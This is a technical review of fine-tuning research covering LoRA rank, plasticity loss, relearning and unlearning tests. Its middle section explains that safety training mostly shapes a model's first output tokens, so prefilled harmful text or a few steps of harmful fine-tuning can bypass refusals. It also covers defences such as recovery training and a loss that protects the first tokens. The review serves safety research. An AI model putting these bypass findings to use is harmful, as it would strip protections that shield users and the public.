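| Adapter | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| QuanTA | 84.0% | 72.2% | 65.8% |

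Each run made one pass through the problems, so a larger batch also meant fewer training steps. This helps explain the decline at rank 8, where the run at batch size 256 was still improving steadily when training ended. The runs at rank 64 and above stayed near zero throughout. A second random seed gave almost the same results at rank 64, and sampling up to 16 answers per problem raised the score at rank 256 to only 6.6%.

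Plasticity loss can't explain the failure, because the same starting weights learned well at rank 1. High-rank updates aren't harmful in themselves either, since QuanTA, an adapter that builds them from few weights, kept working at every batch size. Its 84.0% came from an unusually good run, but over three seeds QuanTA averaged 75.1% and full fine-tuning averaged 73.2%, with standard deviations of about 8 to 10 points.

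The abstract of the ICML version attributed the failure to degenerate solutions that earn the reward without coherent reasoning. The full paper is more cautious. Kazakov and Javat measured the effective rank of each update, which is 10 if ten directions are equally strong and lower if a few of them dominate. It was 13.8 at rank 64, which worked, and 18.0 at rank 256, which failed. The failed update was therefore spread across slightly more directions, although it used only a small part of its nominal rank.

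Thinking Machines Lab trained the same base model on problems from the same collection and saw no such collapse. An important difference is that it chose the best learning rate for each rank, while Kazakov and Javat used one rate for all ranks. They acknowledge that tuning the learning rate for each rank could move the point of failure, and also list batch size, training length and the learning-rate schedule as possible reasons for the disagreement.

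### Raising the rank as a test

If a model learns poorly with LoRA, raising the rank can help show why. An improvement suggests that the low rank was at least part of the problem. If even full fine-tuning doesn't help, the cause may be the starting weights, though it may also be the data, the reward or the training settings.

A fuller test trains both an early and a late checkpoint on an unfamiliar task, once with a low-rank adapter and once with all the weights. The following invented gains show what the two explanations predict:

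| Cause of poor learning | Early, low rank | Late, low rank | Early, all weights | Late, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank limit | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Plasticity loss | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Both | 5 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

Testing only the late checkpoint at low rank would have shown a gain of 5, 6 or 3 points but revealed little about the cause. Comparing the columns separates the effect of the rank limit from that of earlier training. Biderman and colleagues varied the rank but started from only one checkpoint, so their results show that the limit reduced learning but not whether long pretraining had reduced it too.

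The learning rate has to be tuned separately in each of the four conditions, or the results may reflect poorly chosen settings. The scale factor α/r also needs care because, with α fixed at 32, it falls from 2 at rank 16 to 0.125 at rank 256. When Biderman and colleagues trained a rank-256 adapter on code, α = 512 did much better than α = 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines Lab kept α at 32 and couldn't improve on it, so the best choice seems to depend on the task or other parts of the set-up.

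A higher nominal rank doesn't guarantee a more varied update either. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* notes that LoRA often uses far fewer directions than its rank allows. If raising the rank doesn't improve the scores, it is worth measuring the update to check whether training used the extra directions.

This test could wrongly suggest plasticity loss when a model fails for another reason. Kazakov and Javat also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus-8B, which scored below 4% on the difficult problems with both LoRA and the less restrictive QuanTA. A simpler explanation than plasticity loss is that the two models rarely solved such problems and so received almost no reward, a difficulty that a test with SFT would avoid. If long pretraining were the cause, Qwen3-8B should have done worst, but it learned well after pretraining on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with about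 15 trillion for each of the other two.

### LoRA over long sequences of tasks

Training one adapter shows how a rank limit affects learning, but it can't show whether repeated LoRA training makes the network less able to learn. To test that, developers would have to merge each adapter into the weights before training the next.

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on six tasks in a row. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but the LoRA models then lost their earlier skills faster, especially at the lowest ranks. Each adapter added its own intruder dimensions to the weights, and these accumulated. The researchers retrained the final classification layer before every test, so the decline wasn't just due to a mismatch in that layer. However, their main result concerns forgetting, and six tasks are few compared with the thousands Dohare and colleagues used.

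*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) finds a different effect of rank in a theoretical model. In simulations with two tasks, raising the rank helped the model learn the second task but made it forget more of the first. Once the rank exceeded the number of independent features in the second task, raising it further increased forgetting but barely improved learning. The theory covers only a single change of task, so it doesn't include the build-up that Shuttleworth and colleagues saw.

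The bit count is also consistent with *Simple Recipe Works*, where robot-control models kept learning new tasks despite the rank limit. Their rank-32 adapter had about 100 million weights, and training used only about 50,000 attempts.

Methods that protect old skills can also make a model learn less over time. *Continual Diffusion with STAMINA* (2023) examines an image generator trained with C-LoRA, which penalises changes that would disturb earlier tasks. The weights changed a lot during the first few tasks and then almost stopped changing. The paper attributes this to the penalty becoming more restrictive as the weights moved away from their original values. If so, the penalty would make the model learn poorly even if the network could still learn well without it.

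*KeepLoRA* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) restricts updates more strictly, in models that handle images and text. It keeps each new update orthogonal to the strongest directions in the pretrained weights and to the main directions used by earlier tasks. This protects old skills, but leaves fewer free directions after every task. Suppose a layer has 1,024 input directions, and the method reserves 600 for the pretrained weights and 20 more for each task. After 21 tasks, only 4 are left. A developer could distinguish this shortage from plasticity loss by lifting the restriction for one new task and checking whether the model learns it normally.

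Researchers have also measured learning ability directly during repeated fine-tuning. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, found that it declined over long training and traced part of the decline to the readout, the matrix that turns the network's final signals into scores for each token. During training, the error signal has to pass back through this matrix to reach the earlier layers. If w is the readout and g the error in the token scores, the earlier layers receive

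wᵀg

When the readout responds weakly in the directions a new task needs, this signal is small and the earlier layers learn slowly. Restoring the readout recovered part of the lost learning ability.

Researchers often apply LoRA only to the attention and feed-forward matrices, which leaves the readout frozen. This cause of plasticity loss shouldn't arise in that case, though repeated merging could still damage the other layers. Researchers could check for this by running the Vietnamese test of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues after each merge.

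## Safety training concentrated in the first few output tokens

Sparsity and rank describe where an update falls in the weights, while Qi and colleagues studied where safety training changes a model's answers. They found that this part of post-training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, mostly changed the first few tokens.

These models' refusals usually start with the same few words. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a safety-trained version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

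### Comparing two models token by token

To locate the change, Qi and colleagues paired each harmful instruction x with a harmful answer y that another model had written. They gave the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer to both the safety-trained model and its base model, meaning the version before post-training. The KL divergence between their predictions for the next token measures how far training has changed the model at position k:

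KL at position k = KL(trained(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁))

They repeated this for each position in the answer and averaged over the instructions.

Suppose that at the first position, the trained model starts a refusal with probability 0.98 and the base model with probability 0.10. If we count only two options, refusing and complying, the divergence is 2.16. Now suppose that 29 tokens of the harmful answer are in place, and that the trained model continues it with probability 0.80 and the base model with 0.85. The two models now behave almost identically, with a divergence of only 0.009.

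The measured divergence in both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 early in the answer to about 0.5 later. Training had therefore changed the model's predictions at later positions too, but much less.

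A safety-trained model would almost never write these harmful answers itself, so the measurement shows how the model would behave if an answer had already become harmful, rather than how its usual answers differ from the base model's.

### Base models that start with a refusal

Qi and colleagues also tested whether a few opening words could account for most of the safe behaviour. They took base models, which had received no safety training, and started their answers with a refusal. The table shows how often the complete answers were harmful.

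| Opening words | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When given the longest refusal opening, the base models were nearly as safe as the safety-trained models, which gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the instructions without a supplied opening. Pretraining had already made the base models likely to continue a refusal once it had begun. Safety training can therefore succeed on ordinary tests by making the opening words likely, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

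A model that depends on its opening words in this way is easier to misuse, because anything that gets it past those words also bypasses most of its safety training.

### Why the later tokens change so little

Safety training is concentrated in the first few output tokens partly because of the training data. People writing example answers for SFT don't write ones that start helping with a harmful request and then stop. In RL, once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never starts badly, so it has little chance to learn how to recover.

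Even within a refusal, the later tokens have less to teach. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, analysed this for SFT and DPO. They assume that after some position, the base model gives each next token of the answer a probability above 1 − ε. They prove that the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is then smaller than

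C√(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's raw token scores. With ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.2C, and it shrinks to zero as the base model becomes certain. If the training steps are small enough, this remains true throughout training, so the later positions stay close to the base model.

Real models are less certain than the theorem assumes. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues consider even about 0.5 high for ordinary language. With ε = 0.5, the bound is C, which is too loose to rule out a large gradient. The theorem therefore gives a plausible reason for the weaker signal at later positions but does not predict how much weaker it will be.

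Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analysed training that lowers the expected harm of a model's own answers, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer once the first t tokens are known. Young proves that position t contributes

the average covariance of hₜ with ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)

to the gradient of expected harm. If every possible token at that position leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and training has no reason to prefer one token over another.

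The strength of this signal depends on how much the token at position t changes the expected harm. Young measures this by the average variance of hₜ given the earlier tokens, and these variances add up to the total variance of harm. Suppose half of a model's answers open with a refusal and are always harmless, while the other half open by complying and are harmful 80% of the time. Harm then has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, of which the opening accounts for 0.16 and the later tokens for 0.08. If complying always led to harm, the later tokens would account for none of the variance.

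Young concludes that better optimisation or longer training under this objective would not extend the effect of safety training past the first few tokens. This applies to training on the model's own answers, where whether the model refuses early on determines the outcome, but not to methods that show the model harmful text from another source and train it on what should come next.

Bach and colleagues instead propose that the training signal weakens as it passes through longer stretches of earlier text. They also found that the tokens the base model still favoured more than the trained model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Some of the remaining difference between early and late positions may therefore concern style more than safety.

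### Training on answers that recover

If models don't learn to recover because they never see a bad start, developers can supply some. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer:

loss = −0.2 log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ) − 0.8 log π(y′ | x′)

In half the cases, k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the other half, k was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests x′ with the original model's own answers y′, to keep the model's other behaviour the same.

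The training raised the KL divergence from the base model at later positions, as intended. When a response began with five tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful results fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's AlpacaEval win rate against an older model, a measure of general usefulness, dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The protection from recovery training weakens as a harmful answer gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with the same kind of training. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set. The model without recovery training refused in at most 1.3% of cases.

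Young's theory suggests a related remedy, which is to penalize the model whenever it fails to start recovering from a bad passage. At positions after the output's harmfulness is already determined, the optimal model under this penalty adds a fixed amount β to the log-odds of a recovery token. If the base model would recover with probability 1%, β = 5 raises that to 60%. In this theory, safety training has little effect at later positions only because the usual objective provides no training signal there, and adding a signal changes the model's behavior at those positions.

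### A loss that protects the first tokens

Recovery training extends the safe behaviour further into an answer. Qi and colleagues also tried to make that behaviour harder to undo. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the loss, the gradient and the change in the model's outputs were all largest at the first few tokens. This helps explain why six gradient steps removed most of its refusals.

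They therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that limits changes at chosen positions:

loss = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)])

Here π is the model during fine-tuning, π₀ is the safety-trained model it started from, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fraction measures how much more likely the training token has become since fine-tuning began. The constant βₜ sets how strictly the loss limits the change at position t.

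The gradient of this loss is the ordinary SFT gradient with a weight at each position:

wₜ = 2σ(−βₜ log [π/π₀])

At the start, π equals π₀, so every weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As a token becomes more likely, its weight falls, and training does less to raise its probability further. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at positions two to five, and 0.89 at later positions. The model can therefore keep learning the rest of an answer while the opening stays nearly fixed.

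The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful instructions before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary SFT | Harmful answers, protected | Task score, ordinary SFT | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
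| Mathematics problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the model's first few output tokens prevented most of the damage to safety, which is good evidence that changes to those tokens cause the damage. The limit reduced the gains from fine-tuning only slightly except in mathematics, where the protected model lost about a quarter of the gain. Gemma showed no such reduction. The method only helps when the company running the fine-tuning chooses the loss function, as it can when customers fine-tune a model through its service.

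*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a later version that protects particular tokens instead of positions. It compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model, picks the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most on harmful questions, and constrains those tokens during fine-tuning.

### Signs of harm deep in an answer

Zhang and colleagues found evidence that a model continuing a harmful answer still detects that the text is harmful, but that this doesn't cause it to stop.

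Chat software puts a short marker before each of the model's turns. Zhang and colleagues inserted this marker again partway through an answer, recorded the model's activations there, and trained a linear classifier on them to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. The classifier was more than 99.5% accurate across several model families. Activations at the last ordinary token of the answer were less informative. On other test sets, the classifier still flagged nearly all harmful answers after 2,500 tokens.

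The classifier's accuracy alone doesn't show that safety training put this information there. After hundreds of tokens of harmful text, any model that tracks the content of its context might carry signals that a classifier could use.

In a second experiment, without a classifier, Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. At a depth of 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B now refused in 79% to 94% of cases, so it could act on the information without new training. The marker signals the start of a new turn, where safety training has the most effect. The result therefore fits the idea that refusal is tied to the start of an answer, while the knowledge needed for it is available throughout.

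Zhang and colleagues also found that recovery training is easy to undo. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, their recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate fell from 90% to 10% when 100 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. The linear classifier still caught more than 99% after 1,000 steps. Qi and colleagues had reported that recovery training made Llama-2 more durable under harmless fine-tuning, but they tested ordinary harmful requests, where the model only has to open with a refusal. So safe behaviour that reaches further into an answer is not necessarily harder to remove.

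### Curriculum training

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) extended the effect of safety training beyond the first few output tokens without writing any recovery examples. They used DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, moving from easy to hard pairs in three stages. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's own answer is closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. DPO normally limits how far the model moves from a fixed reference copy, but here the newly trained model becomes the reference after each stage.

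They tested versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other people had removed the original safety training. To measure depth, they took 200 unsafe answers and calculated the suppression of each token:

suppression at position t = log(probability before training) − log(probability after training)

Total suppression over the first 128 positions was about three times as large with the curriculum as with standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the curriculum raised average suppression from 3.3 to 9.0. A suppression of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 makes it about 8,000 times less likely.

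Standard DPO had therefore already changed the later positions considerably. Young's result does not rule this out, because DPO trains on complete unsafe answers that the model did not have to generate. The curriculum raised suppression by a factor of 2.7 in the later positions and about 3 overall, so it strengthened the whole effect rather than shifting it to later positions. Much of the increase may come from replacing the reference after each stage, which lets the model move further in total.

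Strongly suppressing one unsafe answer doesn't guarantee a refusal, since the model may continue with other unsafe text. When Kumar and colleagues started answers with harmful text, the average share of harmful results was 45% with standard DPO and 23% with the curriculum. On ordinary harmful requests from three other test sets, the average was 23.5% with standard DPO and 9.9% with the curriculum.

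### Reasoning models

Many newer models reason at length before they answer. This could make safety less dependent on the first few output tokens, since the model can still identify a harmful request later in its reasoning and refuse it.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that thinking tokens rarely help with safety in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A linear classifier using the model's internal signals at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant answer, so guessing gives 0.5.) The word the model wrote at that position was of little use for predicting refusal.

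They then cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight answers from each point. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the answers agreed about as often as they would if 19 in 20 had the same outcome. The later text often seemed to weigh both sides, but about 74% of these apparent reversals came when the outcome was already nearly certain. Turning the reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts.

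An early decision doesn't necessarily mean that the update was shallow. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some requests are so clearly harmful or harmless that a good model should decide at once. They also didn't compare the models with their base versions, so their results show when the models decide but not which token positions safety training changed.

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with three models from the same families that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Both kinds showed similar internal signals of refusal while reading a harmful request. At the first token of the answer, the signal dropped sharply in the reasoning models based on Llama-8B and Qwen-14B, but much less in the one based on Qwen-7B.

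Yang and colleagues then froze each model and trained a single artificial token placed at the start of its reasoning. For the Llama-based model, this meant training just 4,096 numbers. Its share of harmful answers on one test fell from 37.3% to 2.2%, but it also refused more harmless requests (11.6% instead of 5.2%) and did worse on a mathematics competition. A token trained in the same way but placed before the user's request did not help.

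Reasoning models can learn deeper safety if their training requires it. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) applies the idea of recovery examples to RL. Some training prompts come with the beginning of an unsafe line of reasoning, and the model is rewarded for returning to a safe answer. This eventually made models safer than ordinary RL did, even on prompts without an unsafe start. Adding an unsafe start to every safety prompt worked less well, because the model then never learned to begin safely by itself.

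Two other methods change which tokens have high KL divergence. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that the divergence stays high through the reasoning and the answer on safety questions, but low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first assesses the request and then writes an explicit decision. The divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Safety training therefore does not have to concentrate the divergence in the first few tokens, although it commonly does.

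### Token depth, weight changes and learning ability

A model uses the same weights at every position, so training can't update a separate set of weights for the first few tokens. An update may still have its strongest effect on those tokens because the model's activations at the start of an answer differ from those later on. Such an update can change many weights or few, and its rank can be high or low. Qi and colleagues compared models' outputs rather than their weights, and note that safety may have kinds of depth other than the number of tokens.

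A low-rank weight update can affect tokens deep into an answer. Kumar and colleagues' training affected tokens more than 100 positions in, but it used LoRA at rank 16 on only two of the matrices in each attention layer. For Llama-3-8B, that is about 6.8 million trainable weights, less than 0.1% of the model.

Llama-2-7B-Chat learned to recover from bad starts with 256 harmful instructions and about 160 steps of further training. This is evidence against plasticity loss as the reason it had refused only in its opening words, since more training should have achieved little if its weights could no longer learn. The earlier training had lacked suitable examples.

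Llama-2-7B is a weak test of plasticity loss because it was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 300 per weight, which is few by later standards. Qwen3-8B was pretrained on about 4,500 tokens per weight, past the point where a decline begins under the power law of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues. With the same data and starting weights, its average share of harmful answers was 38% after standard DPO and 13% after curriculum training, so the starting weights can't have been what held standard DPO back.

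Kumar and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. If all three sizes had the same amount of pretraining, the smallest had by far the most tokens per weight, so plasticity loss should have affected it most. Instead, standard DPO worked best on the smallest model and worst on the largest. This comparison used a single random seed, and larger models may be better at giving harmful answers.

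None of these experiments trained an early and a late checkpoint on the same safety data, so a modest decline in learning ability could have gone unnoticed. The models in the curriculum experiments had also received safety training, which other people later removed. Some of what they learned may therefore have been old behaviour coming back.

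## Skills that return after brief retraining

A model that quickly learns to refuse may be relearning something it once knew. Psychologists have used relearning speed to measure memory since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work in the 1880s. Someone who can no longer recite a list may still relearn it faster than they would learn a new one, and the time saved shows that some memory remains. According to *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021), Hetherington and Seidenberg first used relearning to measure forgetting in neural networks in 1989.

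How quickly a lost skill returns depends both on how much of it is left and on how fast the network learns. Suppose that a healthy network needs 1,000 steps to learn a skill from nothing, and that relearning takes time in proportion to the part that is missing:

| Network | Share of the skill left | Steps to relearn it | Steps to learn a comparable new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | 100 | 1,000 |
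| Learns half as fast | 90% | 200 | 2,000 |
| Healthy | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Learns half as fast | None | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The second network still regains the old skill in 200 steps, even though it now learns at half its earlier speed. This loss of plasticity appears only in the last column.

### A collapse within 150 steps

Zheng and colleagues trained a language model on statements about 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

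To test whether the model had retained what it learned earlier, they took checkpoints from this training, trained each for one pass on questions about half of the people it had learned about earlier, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and still 96% for the last one. The retraining data did not contain the test answers, so the model must have retained them and lost only the ability to produce them when asked.

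In a test with Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model's safety score recovered after far less training than one pass through questions about 50,000 people. A small amount of fine-tuning had lowered the score from 100% to 0%, and ten passes through ten example refusals raised it to about 99%.

These results explain some cases of forgetting and reversal without appealing to plasticity loss. The first model learned the facts about the new people almost perfectly, so it could still learn. However, the experiment did not compare its learning speed with an earlier checkpoint's.

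Zheng and colleagues traced much of the collapse to the bottom layers, which process the input first. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question training had, which suggests that they were undoing it. Later steps moved the bottom layers in almost orthogonal directions. The researchers therefore tried freezing these layers while the model learned about the new people:

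| Method | Accuracy on old people | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Best alternative without old data | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Bottom seven layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| 20% of the old data mixed in | 76.9% | 99.9% |

Freezing prevented part of the collapse, but accuracy stayed well below the 96% that retraining could recover. Freezing can also hinder learning. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned a series of new facts, freezing six layers from the start lowered its success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%. Freezing only one layer, after the first batch of facts, raised it to 70.9%.

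### Facts that stay hidden

Palit and colleagues found that forgotten biographies partly returned without retraining. They attribute this kind of collapse to a shift shared by the old facts. Because questions about different people have similar wording, training on new facts pushes the model's internal signals for all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. The signals still differ from one old fact to another, but the model's answers no longer reflect those differences. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift from their small model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only a slow decline remained.

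In that model, further training reversed much of the shift. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, a strong shared push towards the new answers made those answers harder to tell apart, so training weakened the push.

Recall of old facts does not always recover. Palit and colleagues taught the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B two kinds of new facts. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, recall of old facts fell and then recovered. When they were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of old facts kept falling even after the model had learned all the new ones. The kind of product gives a clue to its maker, so the shared shift remained useful and training never reversed it.

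The model seemed to have permanently lost facts it had learned earlier, but removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of them. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A skill that seems lost may therefore only be hidden by the updates.

A different prompt is sometimes enough to recover a skill. Palit and colleagues credit this finding to Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan's *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, first released in 2023. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so this kind of recovery shows that the skill survived but doesn't show how well the network can still learn.

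### A thin change over an old skill

Jain and colleagues examined how fine-tuning affected an older skill inside small models. They took a model that had learned mainly to count the letter "a" in a string and fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some of the training data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a". On those strings, the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one, an example of a thin "wrapper" around the older skill.

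After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count "a" and damaged its ability to count "b". A linear classifier could still predict the number of "a"s from the model's internal activations. The skill was less well preserved at a higher learning rate, so fine-tuning does not always leave the old computation intact.

They also retrained the models to count "a". The skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps if the original training had included plenty of counting of both letters, but took about 3,000 if the model had rarely counted "b" before fine-tuning. A comparison model that had never learned to count "a" needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate, so the old skill saved only about a third of the steps when "b" had been rare.

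Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that wrote simple stories. They trained some models to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. The table compares one of these with a model that had never seen a story with a twist:

| Model | Stories with a twist at the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had learned to write twists, then to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
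| Had never seen twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models started at the same level, so the first model's faster early progress is evidence of a leftover skill. The exact figures are less reliable, because nearly all the percentages reported for this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each may come from only 16 stories.

These experiments explain how a small later change can reverse a trained behaviour. They are weaker evidence about plasticity because the comparison models had different training histories and may have differed in their general ability to learn.

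### Forgotten facts and facts never learned

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) avoided this problem by comparing learned and unlearned facts in the same networks. Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". For the control facts, the model saw the name and the answer in separate sentences but never learned that they belonged together. A second run swapped the two groups, so every fact was taught in one run and used as a control in the other.

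The models then trained on a stream of other new facts. After 100 steps, near the point of greatest forgetting, Zhou retrained them on the original facts one at a time. The models relearned these facts about 0.69 steps sooner than they learned the control facts. A completely new fact took about four steps, so earlier learning reduced the number of steps by about 18%.

This advantage seems to come from having learned the correct pairing of name and answer, rather than from practice at answering questions about the same name. To test this, Zhou taught the models wrong answers for a third group of facts. The models then learned the correct answers no faster than they learned the control facts.

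The saving is small compared with the recovery that Zheng and colleagues saw, but the tests differ. Zheng and colleagues restored a general way of answering questions, which brought back thousands of facts at once. Zhou retrained each fact separately, and the models learned even new facts in so few steps that there was little time to save. The models also hadn't completely forgotten the old answers and still favoured them slightly, but the saving remained after a statistical adjustment for this.

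General learning ability can't explain the difference, because each network contained both kinds of fact. Researchers could also use this method to measure plasticity by comparing how quickly an early and a late checkpoint learn completely new facts.

### From hidden to erased

A hidden skill can eventually disappear if training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) took small models that had learned an invented grammar and fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their own output, but could still interpret those rules in text they were given. They lost the ability to interpret them only after orders of magnitude more training.

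Luo and colleagues attribute the two losses to different kinds of weight change. At first, the gradients consistently push the model away from the missing rules. Then random variation between batches slowly moves the weights and damages the internal signals that represent those rules. Random steps partly cancel, so the distance they cover grows only with the square root of their number. To move the same distance at a tenth of the learning rate, a weight needs 100 times as many random steps, but only 10 times as many steps in a consistent direction. The experiments matched both predictions. A low learning rate therefore greatly lengthens the period in which a skill is hidden but intact.

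The researchers then took models from different points in fine-tuning, retrained them on the full grammar, and compared them with a new network. Models taken soon after the missing rules had vanished from the output relearned all but the simplest level of the grammar much faster than the new network learned it. Models taken after the internal signals had decayed had lost most of this advantage, and relearned three of the four levels more slowly than the new network.

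Even here, slow relearning is hard to interpret. Relearning began to slow while a linear classifier could still read the missing rules almost perfectly from the model's internal signals. Fine-tuning had kept making the rules less likely in the output, so retraining had more to undo. The late models that did worse than a new network may also have lost plasticity, or their rules may only have been deeply suppressed. Training them on an unfamiliar grammar would help separate these causes. The relearning results also come from a single random seed.

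Real language data showed a similar pattern, but with a much shorter gap. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a bilingual model on English alone, it stopped producing French well before its internal representation of French began to deteriorate, at around 100 steps. The model recovered French almost immediately if they put it back into the training data before that point, but relearned it much less well if they did so later.

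### Testing whether unlearning worked

The difference between hidden and erased knowledge matters most in unlearning, where developers try to remove knowledge on purpose. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classifies knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can recover it. Several unlearning methods pass this test, but the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. A relearning test would classify that knowledge as hidden.

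A relearning test must not teach the model the answers again. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains on paragraphs about the removed subject that leave out the answers to the test questions. Zheng and colleagues similarly tested models on people who were not in the retraining data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that a concept removed by either of two common unlearning methods could return even when it was absent from the retraining data.

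Measurements of a model's internal signals can partly predict how fast knowledge will return. In *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), models needed fewer retraining steps when the supposedly removed knowledge was more accessible in these signals (rank correlation −0.70). Accessibility correlated more weakly with how much knowledge returned (0.35). Zhou notes that this measure does not reliably identify which individual facts will return.

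If unlearning has damaged the whole network, a skill's slow return does not prove that the skill was erased. Zhou had a similar problem when trying to produce deeper forgetting. One aggressive method made the learned and control facts equally hard to recall, but it also raised the model's perplexity to about 1,900. Zhou excluded the result because the model had effectively stopped working.

### The pull of pretraining

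Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that post-training is easy to reverse because it uses much less data than pretraining. They treat a language model as a compression program. If the model gives the next token probability p, an efficient code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. Better predictions therefore let the text be stored in fewer bits. A model with limited capacity saves the most space by fitting its largest dataset well, even at the expense of smaller ones.

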